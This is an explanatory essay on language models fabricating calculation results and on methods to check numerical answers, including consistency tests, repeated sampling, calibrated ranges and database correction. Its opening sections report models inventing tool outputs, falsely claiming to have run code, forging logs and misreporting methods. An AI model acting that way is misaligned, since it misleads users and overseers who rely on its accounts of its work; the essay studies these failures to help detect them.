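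An agent can also invent a value after a tool has run. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which the tool always returned something unusable. Overall, 14.1% of the replies were dishonest, meaning the model either stated a value that the output did not support or declined for an invented reason. When the tool reported an error, no replies were dishonest. When it reported "ok" but returned an unusable value, such as one that was empty, corrupted or out of date, the rate reached 45.3%.

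That result matters for scientific software because a solver can finish normally without reaching a stable energy, and the script that runs it may still report success. Sethi and colleagues also checked nine widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

### Whether users notice

O'Brien and colleagues give examples of users who noticed an invented result, but don't report how often this happened. One was the user who ran the parameter-counting script. Another was playing a chess-like game and asked the model to call a random function to choose the rook's moves. The model wrote that the function had returned 3. When the user later asked whether it had really called anything, the model wrote, after some pressing, that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". In other chats, users didn't comment on the invented output.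 Most of the chats in which users wanted a calculation contain no sign that the user checked the result, but the chats wouldn't show checks made elsewhere.

The researchers counted how often the model corrected users' expectations by saying it lacked an ability. It did so in 35.7% of the chats in which users asked it to run code and 25.9% of those in which they used it as a calculator. The share was 62.9% when users asked for an image or other non-text output, which a text-only model can't fake the way it can fake a program's output.

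Users also repeated some kinds of request more than others. Of the IP addresses used to ask the model to run code, 10% were used to ask again in another chat. The figure was 9% for calculations and zero for images and similar outputs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people learn from failures they can see but may not learn when the model falsely reports success. Alternatively, people who asked for a picture and didn't get one may have stopped using the service.

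These figures are approximate. The correction rates come from an automatic search for phrases such as "I cannot", and nobody checked the search's accuracy. The sample also favoured chats in which the model refused over chats in which it wrote a program. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

Human annotators can also miss invented results. In Gurram's study, three annotators marked agents' answers as right or wrong using a description of each task, without seeing the tool's correct output. The study compared 85 of their verdicts with what the tools would have returned. In eight of the cases where a verdict did not match the tool's output, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

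### Current models

The best recent test for false claims of having run a scientific calculation found very few. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 436 problems in atmospheric science. In one condition the models wrote programs for the researchers to run, and in the other they calculated in text. The researchers then searched the replies of eight model configurations for claims that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result.

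The search flagged 26 replies out of roughly 20,000, assuming every configuration completed all its planned runs. Two experts confirmed ten of the 26 as fabricated. Eight of those came from ClimateGPT, a pair of older models specialised in climate science, two came from Qwen-3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and none came from a frontier model.

The real rate may be higher, because the search looked only for certain wordings and did not cover the models' hidden reasoning. The problems also gave models little reason to make such claims, since nobody asked them to run a program themselves or to certify that they had. A prompt like the one Halstead and Westover used might well produce more of these claims.

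Ran and colleagues also found a milder kind of false account, in which a frontier model did run a calculation but misreported the method. In a problem about how smoke or other emissions spread downwind, GPT-5.5 claimed to have used the specified Turner coefficients but calculated with the Briggs formulas instead.

Reports from users of coding agents suggest that the problem persists. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 86 incidents in which an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. In another 53, the agent forged evidence such as terminal logs or data. Because these are collected incidents, they do not show how often the problem occurs. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an unofficial page, collects user reports about a stronger model. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 invented output after the software cancelled some of the commands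 the model had sent together. This is weak evidence, but it involves long sessions with many tool calls, which the atmospheric science test did not cover.

Some system cards from 2026 measure related behaviour. Anthropic tests for what it calls "input hallucination", which includes pretending to have a tool, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models frequently wrote both a tool request and an invented result, as if a program had run. Mythos Preview instead responded that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It scored 84.8% on requests that needed a missing capability, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. These scores cover missing capabilities in general, not calculations specifically.

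One of the deception tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking checks for a habit of GPT-5.1 Thinking, which used its calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The tool did run, but not for a calculation the user needed. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 describes a case closer to falsely claiming to have run a calculation. In a simulation of the company's internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to add an unjustified statement that an equation had been computed and verified.

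## Checking a number without a reference value

People who ask a model to calculate a value usually don't have the correct one to compare with the answer. They can still check the answer against physical laws, the model's answers to related questions, and its answers when asked the same question again. Many wrong numbers fail a quick check, though some pass all of them.

Suppose the chemist asks again for the Hartree–Fock energy of water in the cc-pVDZ basis, with bonds of 0.96 ångström, and the model answers −76.0412 hartree. (This answer and the others in this example are invented to illustrate the checks.) The chemist doesn't know that the correct value is −76.0266 hartree, which makes the answer about 9 kilocalories per mole too low.

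### Checks on a single answer

Checking the units takes a few seconds and catches a formula that gives a force where the question asked for an energy. It misses a wrong factor of 2, because the factor has no unit, and it passes any number followed by a suitable unit. For example, "−76 kilocalories per mole" would pass because that is a unit of energy, although the value is more than 600 times too small.

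The next check is whether the number has the right sign and falls within physical limits. Masses, densities and absolute temperatures must be positive, and a heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can't be more than 50% efficient. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) instructs its AI grader to penalise a whole solution heavily if any quantity in it breaks such a limit. Published data can fail these checks too. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026) mentions a Spanish food database in which some entries listed more than 100 grams of fatty acids per 100 grams of food.

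Water has an unusually tight bound. The lowest possible Hartree–Fock energy is about −76.07 hartree, and a limited basis set can only give a higher value. The energies of the separate atoms add up to about −75.79 hartree in this basis, and a stable molecule must be lower than that. The answer of −76.0412 lies between these limits, so it passes both the bound and the order-of-magnitude check. But the limits are 0.28 hartree apart, or about 176 kilocalories per mole, so the check catches little beyond a misplaced decimal point or a confusion of units.

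If an answer contains several quantities, they must also be consistent with each other. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) uses the three formulas for electrical power: voltage times current, current squared times resistance, and voltage squared divided by resistance. If a model states that 12 volts drive 2 amperes through 5 ohms, the formulas give 24, 20 and 28.8 watts, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. For water, the chemist could also ask for the repulsion between the nuclei and check it in a minute on a pocket calculator, since Coulomb's law gives 9.168 hartree from the three distances. But a model can get the repulsion right and still make up the rest of the answer.

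### Checks that compare related answers

Software testers often don't know a program's correct output, so they run it on related inputs and check whether the outputs have the right relationship. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, called metamorphic testing. The chemist can do the same by asking the model related questions, each in a new conversation where it has no access to its earlier answers.

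| Question | Illustrative answer (hartree) | What physics requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | −76.0412 | | |
| Interaction energy of two water molecules 100 ångström apart | 0.0000 | practically zero | pass |
| Total energy of that pair | −152.0824 | twice the energy of one | pass |
| Same molecule, rotated coordinates | −76.0338 | no change | fail |
| Same molecule, hydrogens listed first | −76.0391 | no change | fail |
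| Both bonds 0.97 ångström | −76.0425 | a small, steady change | fail |
| Both bonds 0.98 ångström | −76.0379 | | |

One way to check an interaction energy is to test a known limit, a special case with a simple answer. The energy should approach zero as the molecules move far apart. For a projectile with air resistance, the limit is zero resistance, where the path must become a parabola. Such a test detects a formula with the wrong structure but misses any error that vanishes in the limit. A model can also easily pass the interaction energy test from general knowledge, because many texts state that distant molecules barely interact.

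The scaling check is nearly as easy to pass with a made-up number. If the first molecule of the pair has the same coordinates as before, the model may repeat its guess and double it. The check catches a model that treats the pair as a new molecule and makes up a new total. A failure doesn't always mean the number was made up, because a few respectable quantum chemistry methods don't give two distant molecules exactly twice the energy of one, though Hartree–Fock does for water.

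The rotation check is harder to pass. The energy depends only on the distances between the particles, so a quantum-chemistry program gives the same result whichever way the molecule points, but a language model receives the rotated coordinates as a different string of digits. The two answers in the table differ by 0.0074 hartree, or 4.6 kilocalories per mole, so at least one of them is wrong by 2.3 kilocalories per mole or more.

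The chemist should rotate the molecule with a program, since *AtomWorld* (2025) found that models apply rotation matrices inconsistently. Repeating the original question a few times also helps. If those answers also vary by 0.007 hartree, the rotation did not cause the difference, though the number is no more trustworthy.

The form of the input affects models' answers about molecules. The evidence for this is good in general but weaker for energies in particular. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) tested o3-mini on matching the atoms in two SMILES strings for the same molecule. The model scored 69% when the strings mostly kept the standard order and 52% when the order was random. Semakin and colleagues did not compare different orientations of the same conformer, so their results don't show how often a frontier model would fail the rotation check.

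A model that identifies water from its bond lengths could pass the rotation check by outputting a recalled value, −76.026633, in every orientation. That value is correct for this geometry, but the last check detects the recall if the model gives the same digits for other bond lengths. Stretching both bonds from 0.96 to 1.00 ångström should raise the energy by roughly 0.005 hartree, or about 3 kilocalories per mole. Between 0.96 and 0.98 ångström, the correct energy rises by about 0.001 hartree per step, while the illustrative answers first fall and then jump.

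Testing for a smooth response takes at least three answers, and a smooth but wrong formula will still pass. If a model estimates the energy from the bond lengths with a badly chosen spring constant, its answers will pass every check in the table. Some real quantities also jump, such as the density of water when it boils, so correct answers can fail the test.

### How many wrong values pass

Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, measured how often answers that pass a physical check are wrong. They showed models images such as X-ray diffraction patterns, asked them questions about materials, and used programs to check the answers. Bragg's law (*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*) gives the angles at which a crystal can reflect X-rays of wavelength *λ* from layers of atoms a distance *d* apart. The diffraction program accepted any stated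 angle within 0.5 degrees of a real reflection.

Across all types of check, the pass rates of nine models ranged from 55.5% to 77.4%. The researchers also gave four of the models a stricter accuracy test, which for diffraction required an angle within 0.1 degrees. Of one model's 62 diffraction answers, 36 passed the physical check but failed the accuracy test.

A tighter tolerance would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Human reviewers agreed with 77.2% of the program's rejections of diffraction answers. Most of the other rejected answers were only just outside the tolerance.

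A check also becomes much less useful once the model is told that its answer failed. Kurban and colleagues told four models about their violations and let them revise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose from 37.3% to 63.9%, and the other three models improved too. But only 29.8% of the four models' final answers about diffraction and 9.9% of those about spectra were right by the stricter test. Most of the improvement came from the models switching to values that passed but were often still wrong. These tasks involved reading images more than calculating, so the percentages may be quite different for energies.

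### Nanoparticles of different sizes

In *SCALAR*, Polat, Serpedin and colleagues (2026) applied several of these checks together. They gave ten models the repeating unit of a crystal and asked for the density, volume and average distance between neighbouring atoms of spherical nanoparticles cut from it, with radii from 10 to 30 ångström. Most of the answer follows from geometry. For example, tripling the radius should multiply the volume by about 27. A simple formula based on this scaling was off by 14.7% for volume and 1.9% for the distance between neighbours.

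The researchers asked each question five times and measured the spread of the answers, their average error, and whether the values changed correctly with radius. The table covers five models that mostly gave readable answers. The prompts contained no examples, and the radii were between 13 and 27 ångström. The table converts the published figures from logarithms to ordinary numbers. The spread and error combine three properties with different units, so they are useful only for comparing models.

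| Model | Trend score (at most 1) | Spread of five answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.91 | 16 | 710 |
| o3-mini | 0.90 | 690 | 1,190 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.78 | 520 | 3,430 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.66 | 6,700 | 11,400 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.48 | 27 | 20,800 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, gave nearly the same answers each time but had by far the largest error of the five. o3-mini's answers varied much more but were much more accurate. Good trends did not guarantee stable values, since o3-mini's trend score almost equalled GPT-5 Mini's but its answers varied about forty times as much.

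At the smallest and largest radii, GPT-5 Mini's spread grew from 16 to about 570 and its error from 710 to about 1,210. With three examples in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all ten models' overall error scores on the benchmark but made several of the models less consistent.

The benchmark also has a "hallucination" score, which combines impossible values, such as negative densities, with contradictions between repeated answers. Polat and colleagues acknowledge that this score overlaps with their measure of spread. None of the properties requires quantum mechanics to calculate, so a model could do well on this benchmark and still make up energies.

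### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling means asking a question several times in separate conversations and measuring how closely the answers agree. The software normally picks each token partly at random, so the answers will match if one string of digits has nearly all the probability, as a well-memorised value would. They will scatter if the probability is spread over many values, so scatter is a sign of doubt. This works only with the randomness switched on, because software that always picks the most probable token will tend to repeat even a pure guess.

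For answers that match exactly or not at all, *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) gives two measures. One is the share of the commonest answer. The other is the entropy,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where *p_k* is the share of answers with value *k*. If seven answers out of ten are the same, two share another value and one is different again, the commonest share is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed.

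Entropy works poorly for calculated values because it treats 2.31 and 2.32 as completely different answers. Izzard and colleagues use the median and the median absolute deviation instead. Suppose five answers for a relative energy are 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 9.0 kilocalories per mole. The median is 2.3. The distances from it are 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 6.7, so the median absolute deviation is 0.2. The outlier barely affects either measure, but it would pull the mean up to 3.5 and the standard deviation to 3.1.

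The method grew out of work on text. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, flags statements in a reply that further samples do not support. Semantic entropy, from the same year, groups answers by meaning and then computes the entropy across the groups. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), SelfCheckGPT scored about 80 on one benchmark with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The score is the percent chance that the method rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing would score 50.

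*Distance Is All You Need* (2025) tested semantic entropy on another small model, Falcon3-7B. On what appears to be the same 0-to-1 scale, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on simple arithmetic word problems. It scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which made it practically useless for them. Sampling 40 answers was no better than sampling five. A likely reason is that entropy mainly reveals missing knowledge and is worse at revealing errors in reasoning, as *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found.

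The best evidence on numerical answers comes from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models. Students had asked the models each question 50 times, using their own prompts. On AIME, a mathematics contest with whole-number answers, agreement among a model's answers correlated with correctness at 0.47 to 0.59 for the two smaller models and 0.31 for the full GPT-4.1. On GPQA, the full model's correlation was 0.20. When at least 80% of its answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

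Agreement can't prove that an answer is correct, because samples from the same model can share its mistakes. A misremembered constant, as in the kidney-function example, can give the same wrong value every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a study in which detectors based on agreement did worse than chance on errors that a model repeats. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, concluded from tests on 16 older models that such detectors measure consistency rather than correctness.

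Agreement between two models is only limited evidence that a number is correct. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that the smaller Claude models and the GPT models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

Changing the form of the question each time improves the check and takes little extra work. *Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) did this with equivalent SMILES strings, and a chemist could do it with rotated coordinates. Guesses that depend on the particular digits in the question should then vary, but a misremembered formula will still give the same wrong answer.

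Researchers may eventually be able to estimate the scatter in a model's answers without asking the same question repeatedly. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained small programs to predict the median and spread of a model's answers from its internal state. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't measure how far the answers are from the truth.

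### How often stated ranges contain the truth

A model can also give a range with its number, such as "1 to 4 kilocalories per mole, with 90% confidence". If the confidence is accurate, about nine in ten such ranges will contain the true value. In the tests so far, the ranges contained it much less often than that.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

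These were small models, but larger and newer ones were also overconfident. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future events, such as the size of a silver shortage. The share of ranges that contained the outcome was lowest for DeepSeek v3.2 (61.5%) and highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (79.1%). Naming the confidence level in the prompt helped. Without it, GPT-5.4's share fell from 75.3% to 68.2%. The models gave wider ranges where their errors were larger, so the width of a range gives some indication of how large the error may be.

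Neither test involved a physical calculation, and a future event is uncertain in a way that a fixed quantity, such as the energy of water, is not. The closest evidence from chemistry is the Busch et al. study described earlier, in which stated uncertainties correlated only weakly with actual errors.

A model's stated confidence can also be checked for consistency, since its confidences in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found average totals of roughly 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the options as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when it presented them as the user's.

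Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction, which needs a set of similar questions with known answers:

1. For each known question, measure how far the true value lies outside the model's range. The distance is negative if the value is inside.
2. Sort these distances. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest.
3. Widen every new range by that amount at both ends.

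With this correction, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 99% of the time. The guarantee holds only if the new question resembles the ones with known answers. A chemist could calibrate a model's ranges on a hundred small organic molecules with computed energies, but could not rely on those ranges for a metal complex.

### How well engineering students spot wrong solutions

A knowledgeable reader is another possible check. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four short solutions by GPT-5.1, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism. One solution in each subject was wrong. The students accepted the wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected the right ones 21.1% of the time. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite conclusion, that students were worse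 at rejecting wrong solutions, but the counts are clear.)

Students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging the solutions, with a correlation of −0.36. Those who felt more confident about spotting errors also tended to do worse, though that result could be due to chance. Neither finding is strong, because there were only 38 students and four questions.

False rejections matter more as models improve. If a model is right 90% of the time and readers make errors at the same rates as these students, about two thirds of the solutions they reject will be right, while only about 1% of the solutions they accept will be wrong.

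The students probably had an easier task than the chemist. They knew that some solutions might be wrong, and their multiple-choice questions covered basic concepts that a reader can reason through, whereas nobody can judge the fourth decimal of a Hartree–Fock energy by reasoning alone.

Readers can catch errors that repeated sampling misses. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each question 100 times, and on two of the mechanics questions it chose the same wrong answer every time. About nine in ten students rejected the two wrong solutions in the survey, both of which came from questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in most trials.

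## Checking a number against databases and correcting it

The checks described so far can only expose a wrong number. If somebody has already measured or calculated the value, a database can both expose the error and supply the right number. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks up a model's claims and gives the model the reference value when a claim fails.

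Most of the tested claims are facts that a model would recall, such as a drug's formula, so the results apply only partly to calculated values. The closest case to a calculated value is formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The reference values come from density functional theory (DFT), but the models must have recalled or estimated theirs.

### How the program works

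The researchers wrote 528 prompts about molecules and crystals and put each one three times to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They sorted the compounds into four groups, from famous ones to rare or recently reported ones. Suppose a prompt concerns the antibiotic ampicillin, and the model's formula has two hydrogen atoms too many:

1. The model writes that ampicillin is C16H21N3O4S.
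2. The program finds the formula in the text and links it to the nearest compound name.
3. It checks that the formula is well formed, then looks up ampicillin in PubChem, a public database of compounds, which lists C16H19N3O4S.
4. Because the two formulas differ, the program sends the model the correct one and asks it to answer again.

If the formulas had matched, the model would have received nothing. For crystals, the program uses the Materials Project, a database of DFT results. For electric dipole moments it uses CCCBDB, a collection of data on small molecules from NIST, the US standards agency. Formulas must match exactly, while formation energies have a tolerance of 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25%. (One electronvolt is about 23 kilocalories per mole.)

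The program could also run a DFT calculation as a last resort, but it never did in the main test. Of the claims it could check, about 41% needed only the test of form, 49% needed a lookup of the compound's identity, and 10% needed a comparison with a tabulated property.

### Correcting formulas

Without the program, the models got 22% of formulas wrong. They made no errors on the best-known compounds but got 58% wrong in the rarest group, which includes recent drugs such as lenacapavir and sotorasib. With the program, the overall error rate fell to 4%. Nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3-235B, which went from 46% to 1%, and DeepSeek v4 Pro, which went from 20% to 2%. GPT-5.5 had few errors to correct, and Claude Sonnet 5 improved only from 10% to 8%.

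These rates leave out replies in which the program could not find a formula for the compound. If those count as failures, the failure rate fell from just under 40% to 25%.

A simpler approach is to look up the compound first and put the facts in every prompt. The models then hardly ever stated a wrong formula, but in 42% of their replies the program could not link any formula to the compound. About two thirds of those replies did contain the correct formula somewhere. The 43% failure rate therefore had more to do with how the models phrased their replies than with what they knew.

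Telling the model to restate the supplied value removes most of this problem. For formation energies, the failure rate was 1% with this instruction, compared with 33% for the check-and-correct program. A developer who knows in advance which value the user needs, and has it in a database, should supply it to the model. Checking afterwards is more useful when nobody knows which compounds the model will mention. It also needs fewer lookups, about 32 per 100 replies for formulas.

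### Why detection limits the gain

The effect of such a program depends on how many errors it finds and how many of those the model corrects. Let *e*_0 be the share of answers that are wrong at first. The program flags a share *r*_d of the wrong answers, and the model corrects each of these with probability *r*_p. A wrong answer therefore stays wrong with probability 1 − *r*_d *r*_p.

The program can also do damage. If it flags a share *f* of the right answers, and the model's second attempt breaks a flagged right answer with probability *b*, then a right answer turns wrong with probability *fb*. Adding the two groups gives the share that is wrong afterwards:

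e_1 = e_0 (1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e_0) f b

For formulas, *e*_0 was 0.22, *r*_d was 0.82 and *r*_p was 0.97. Out of 1,000 answers, 220 would be wrong. The program would flag 180 of them and the model would correct 175, leaving 45 wrong, or 4.5%, which is close to the observed 4%. The calculation ignores the damage term, which was small. Six formulas went from right to wrong and 86 from wrong to right.

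The correction rate was high for every kind of claim, between 80% and 97%, because the model only has to copy a value it has just received. The detection rate ranged from 19% to 94%, so it accounts for most of the difference between kinds of claim.

Formation energy had the lowest detection rate. The models got 31% of these energies wrong, and the program caught only 19% of the errors. Correcting every error it caught would still leave 25% of the energies wrong (0.31 × 0.81). If the program had caught 82% of the errors, as it did for formulas, correcting 80% of those would have lowered the error rate to 11%.

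The observed error rate was 24%, slightly better than the formula allows. The formula assumes that unflagged answers stay the same, but Polat and colleagues compared separate runs of the models. By their counts, the program caught about 22 of some 115 wrong formation energies, yet 45 answers went from wrong to right and 18 went from right to wrong. At least half of the 45 improvements must have another cause, such as chance variation between runs. The drop from 31% to 24% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the program helped with formation energies.

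An answer's format can prevent the program from correcting it. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the program corrected almost none of them because it could not read the subscript characters the model used for numbers. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong, and the program caught none of the 57 errors.

### Other ways to find and fix errors

Polat and colleagues ran three other detectors on the same unchecked answers. In the first, a second model judged the answers without tools. The other two used eight repeated answers from the original model, one measuring their agreement and the other their semantic entropy. In the table, "errors found" is the share of wrong answers that a detector flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of flagged answers that were wrong.

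| | Formulas: errors found | Formulas: correct alarms | Formation energy: errors found | Formation energy: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database program | 92% | 51% | 31% | 55% |
| Model judge | 71% | 86% | 53% | 53% |
| Agreement of repeated answers | 85% | 40% | 67% | 36% |
| Semantic entropy | 93% | 31% | 57% | 51% |

The database program's figures are higher here than in the correction runs because it worked on fixed text. During correction, the model has to restate the same claim in a form the program can read.

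About half of the program's alarms about formulas were false, probably because it sometimes linked a formula to the wrong compound. These false alarms do little harm if the model is also given the right formula. The judge raised far fewer false alarms about formulas, but it relies on memory, and users can't trace its verdicts to a database record.

Repeated sampling worked better on rare formulas than one might expect, because a model's eight answers usually differed instead of all repeating the same wrong formula. For formation energies, it found the most errors of the four methods, and the database program found the fewest.

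Finding an error is of limited use if the model doesn't know the right value. Adding repeated sampling to the correction program as a second stage raised detection of wrong formation energies from 19% to about 95% but did not improve accuracy. With Claude Sonnet 5, the second stage flagged 94% of both wrong and right answers, so a flag did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The second stage also provided no reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again.

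Asking the models to criticise and revise their own answers had almost no effect on formulas. For formation energies, it raised the error rate from 31% to 38%, with 55 right answers turning wrong and 35 wrong answers turning right. Some of that increase may come from grading errors. In Chain-of-Verification, a related method in which the model writes and answers questions about its own draft, about a quarter of the answers used a typographic minus sign that the grading program misread. Correcting for this gave an error rate of 29.5%, about the same as with no checking. The researchers did not correct the self-critique figure, so self-critique clearly failed to help but may not have made the answers worse.

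Older models showed a similar gap between finding and fixing errors. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MOLERR2FIX*, gave models flawed descriptions of molecules. Grok-3 identified 77% of the types of error present, more than any other general model. But when the researchers pointed out the faulty passages and asked for corrections, an AI judge accepted only 7% of Grok-3's corrections and 12.5% of the best model's.

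Generating eight answers and selecting one had a lower error rate on formation energies than the database program (21% against 24%). This can work if the model gives the correct value only some of the time. It can't work if none of the eight answers is correct, as with many rare formulas. It also costs more, at about $212 for the full set of 6,336 replies, compared with about $46 with the database program and $26 without checking.

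The share of a reply's claims that passed the database check was also a better measure of confidence than the models' stated confidence. It predicted whether the reply's answer was correct with an average error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 14 for stated confidence.

### Correct values under a different convention

A database lookup can reject a correct number if the database and the model use different reference conventions. For example, silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, is about 1.1 electronvolts when measured, but about 0.6 when calculated with PBE, the density functional theory approximation behind most Materials Project values.

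That difference is typical. Materials Project's *Electronic Structure* reports a test of 237 compounds in which the calculated gaps were too small by an average factor of 1.6. Multiplying them all by 1.6 would still leave an average error of 0.6 electronvolts.

Polat and colleagues first compared the models' band gaps only with the Materials Project values and flagged 116 as errors. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values. When they accepted either convention, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. (They do not explain the other nine flags, which are hard to reconcile with a rate of zero.)

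If the program had corrected these answers, it would have replaced measured gaps with less accurate calculated ones. The worst cases are materials whose calculated gap is zero. *Discovering physical mechanisms from experiment-simulation mismatches*, a 2026 paper, identifies 66 materials that are semiconductors in experiments but metals in standard Materials Project calculations. Five frontier language models each correctly classified between 22 and 25 of a sample of 25 as semiconductors, but a checker that relied on the calculated values would have marked those answers wrong.

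Materials Project warns that errors in its own processing, rather than the DFT calculation, can produce a listed band gap of zero. Its instructions for checking such an entry include an example with a recalculated gap of 5.84 electronvolts.

Naming DFT as the method isn't enough either. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (2026) compares measured gaps with 1,504 calculated ones. The PBE values were systematically too low, while those from HSE06, a DFT method that takes more computation, were slightly too high on average. A material can therefore have at least three defensible band gaps, one measured and two calculated.

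Formation energies have less of this problem. The DFT values apply at absolute zero and the experimental ones at 298 kelvin, but they differed by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, which is within the program's tolerance. Accepting both conventions changed the verdict on nine answers.

Even a fundamental constant can depend on a convention. The Sackur–Tetrode constant, used to calculate the entropy of a gas of single atoms, has two entries in *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024). It is −1.1517 at a pressure of 100 kilopascals and −1.1649 at 101.325 kilopascals, the older standard. The entropy falls with the logarithm of the pressure, so the difference is

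ln(101.325 / 100) = 0.0132

Polat and colleagues' program initially used the older value and marked models wrong for giving the modern one. The volume of a mole of ideal gas at 0 °C is ambiguous in the same way, since it is 22.71 litres at 1 bar and 22.41 litres at 1 atm.

The best solution is to state the convention in the question and use the same one for the reference value. Accepting any documented convention avoids rejecting correct answers, but it also makes a made-up number more likely to pass. And if a chemist asks for silicon's PBE gap, 1.1 electronvolts is wrong because that is the measured gap. A model that recalls the measured value and presents it as the result of a PBE calculation has confabulated.

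### Gains that came from misread numbers

A checking program can also seem to improve answers when it only misread them the first time. Polat and colleagues found this when they tested the same four models on 35 physical constants. Accuracy appeared to rise from 84% to 99%, but about 23 of the 29 supposed errors were correct values that the program had misread. For example, it would read the charge of the electron, 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, as 1.602176634. When the program rejected a value, the model often rewrote the same value in plainer characters that the program could read, so the answer counted as corrected.

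After the researchers fixed the program, correction made no real difference to accuracy, which was 95.0% without it and 95.7% with it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had every constant right at first, but each changed one or two to wrong values after false alarms. In a rerun with an updated value for the Sackur–Tetrode constant, neither model changed a correct value to a wrong one.

The program had more to correct in the half-lives of 63 radioactive isotopes. Here too, an early version misread numbers with commas or powers of ten, which inflated the initial error rate to 40%. The table shows accuracy after the fix, counting missing and unreadable answers as wrong.

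| Isotopes | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 98% | 99% |
| Common in applications | 95% | 99% |
| Rare | 88% | 90% |
| Superheavy or exotic | 44% | 76% |
| All 63 | 81% | 91% |

After correction, no readable answer was wrong, so the remaining 9% were missing or unreadable. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5 from 82% to 93%, but neither gain is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Half-lives are also facts that have to be looked up, and the program took its corrections from the same source used for grading. The results therefore measure how reliably the program catches and replaces errors, and they would not reveal an error in the source.

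The formula results passed a test for the same problem. If correction had only made formulas easier to read, a smaller share of them should have contained unreadable subscripts afterwards, but the share went from 23.8% to 24.1%.

Grading programs in other evaluations have also failed to read many answers. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) examines how models behave when they use fewer words. On one science test, the grading program could read 49% of Gemma-4-E4B's normal answers and 88% of its shorter ones, so the model's score could have risen even if its answers were no more accurate. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a standard pattern-matching program failed to read between 5% and 47% of one small Llama model's answers, depending on the benchmark.

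Using a model instead of a program to check answers introduces other errors. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports how well three older models graded school mathematics. Gemma-2-27b was too lenient in 15% of cases and GPT-4o was too strict in 10%, and every grading error involved units. Newer models are probably better, but it is still worth checking units separately.

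### From a correct formula to a correct answer

Correcting a formula does not always correct the number calculated from it. Suppose the chemist asks for the molar mass of ampicillin, and the model again writes C16H21N3O4S. That formula gives 351.4 grams per mole, while the right one gives

16 × 12.011 + 19 × 1.008 + 3 × 14.007 + 4 × 15.999 + 32.06 = 349.4

The program will catch the error in the formula, but the model may still repeat 351.4 or make a mistake in the new sum, and a check that covers only formulas will miss both.

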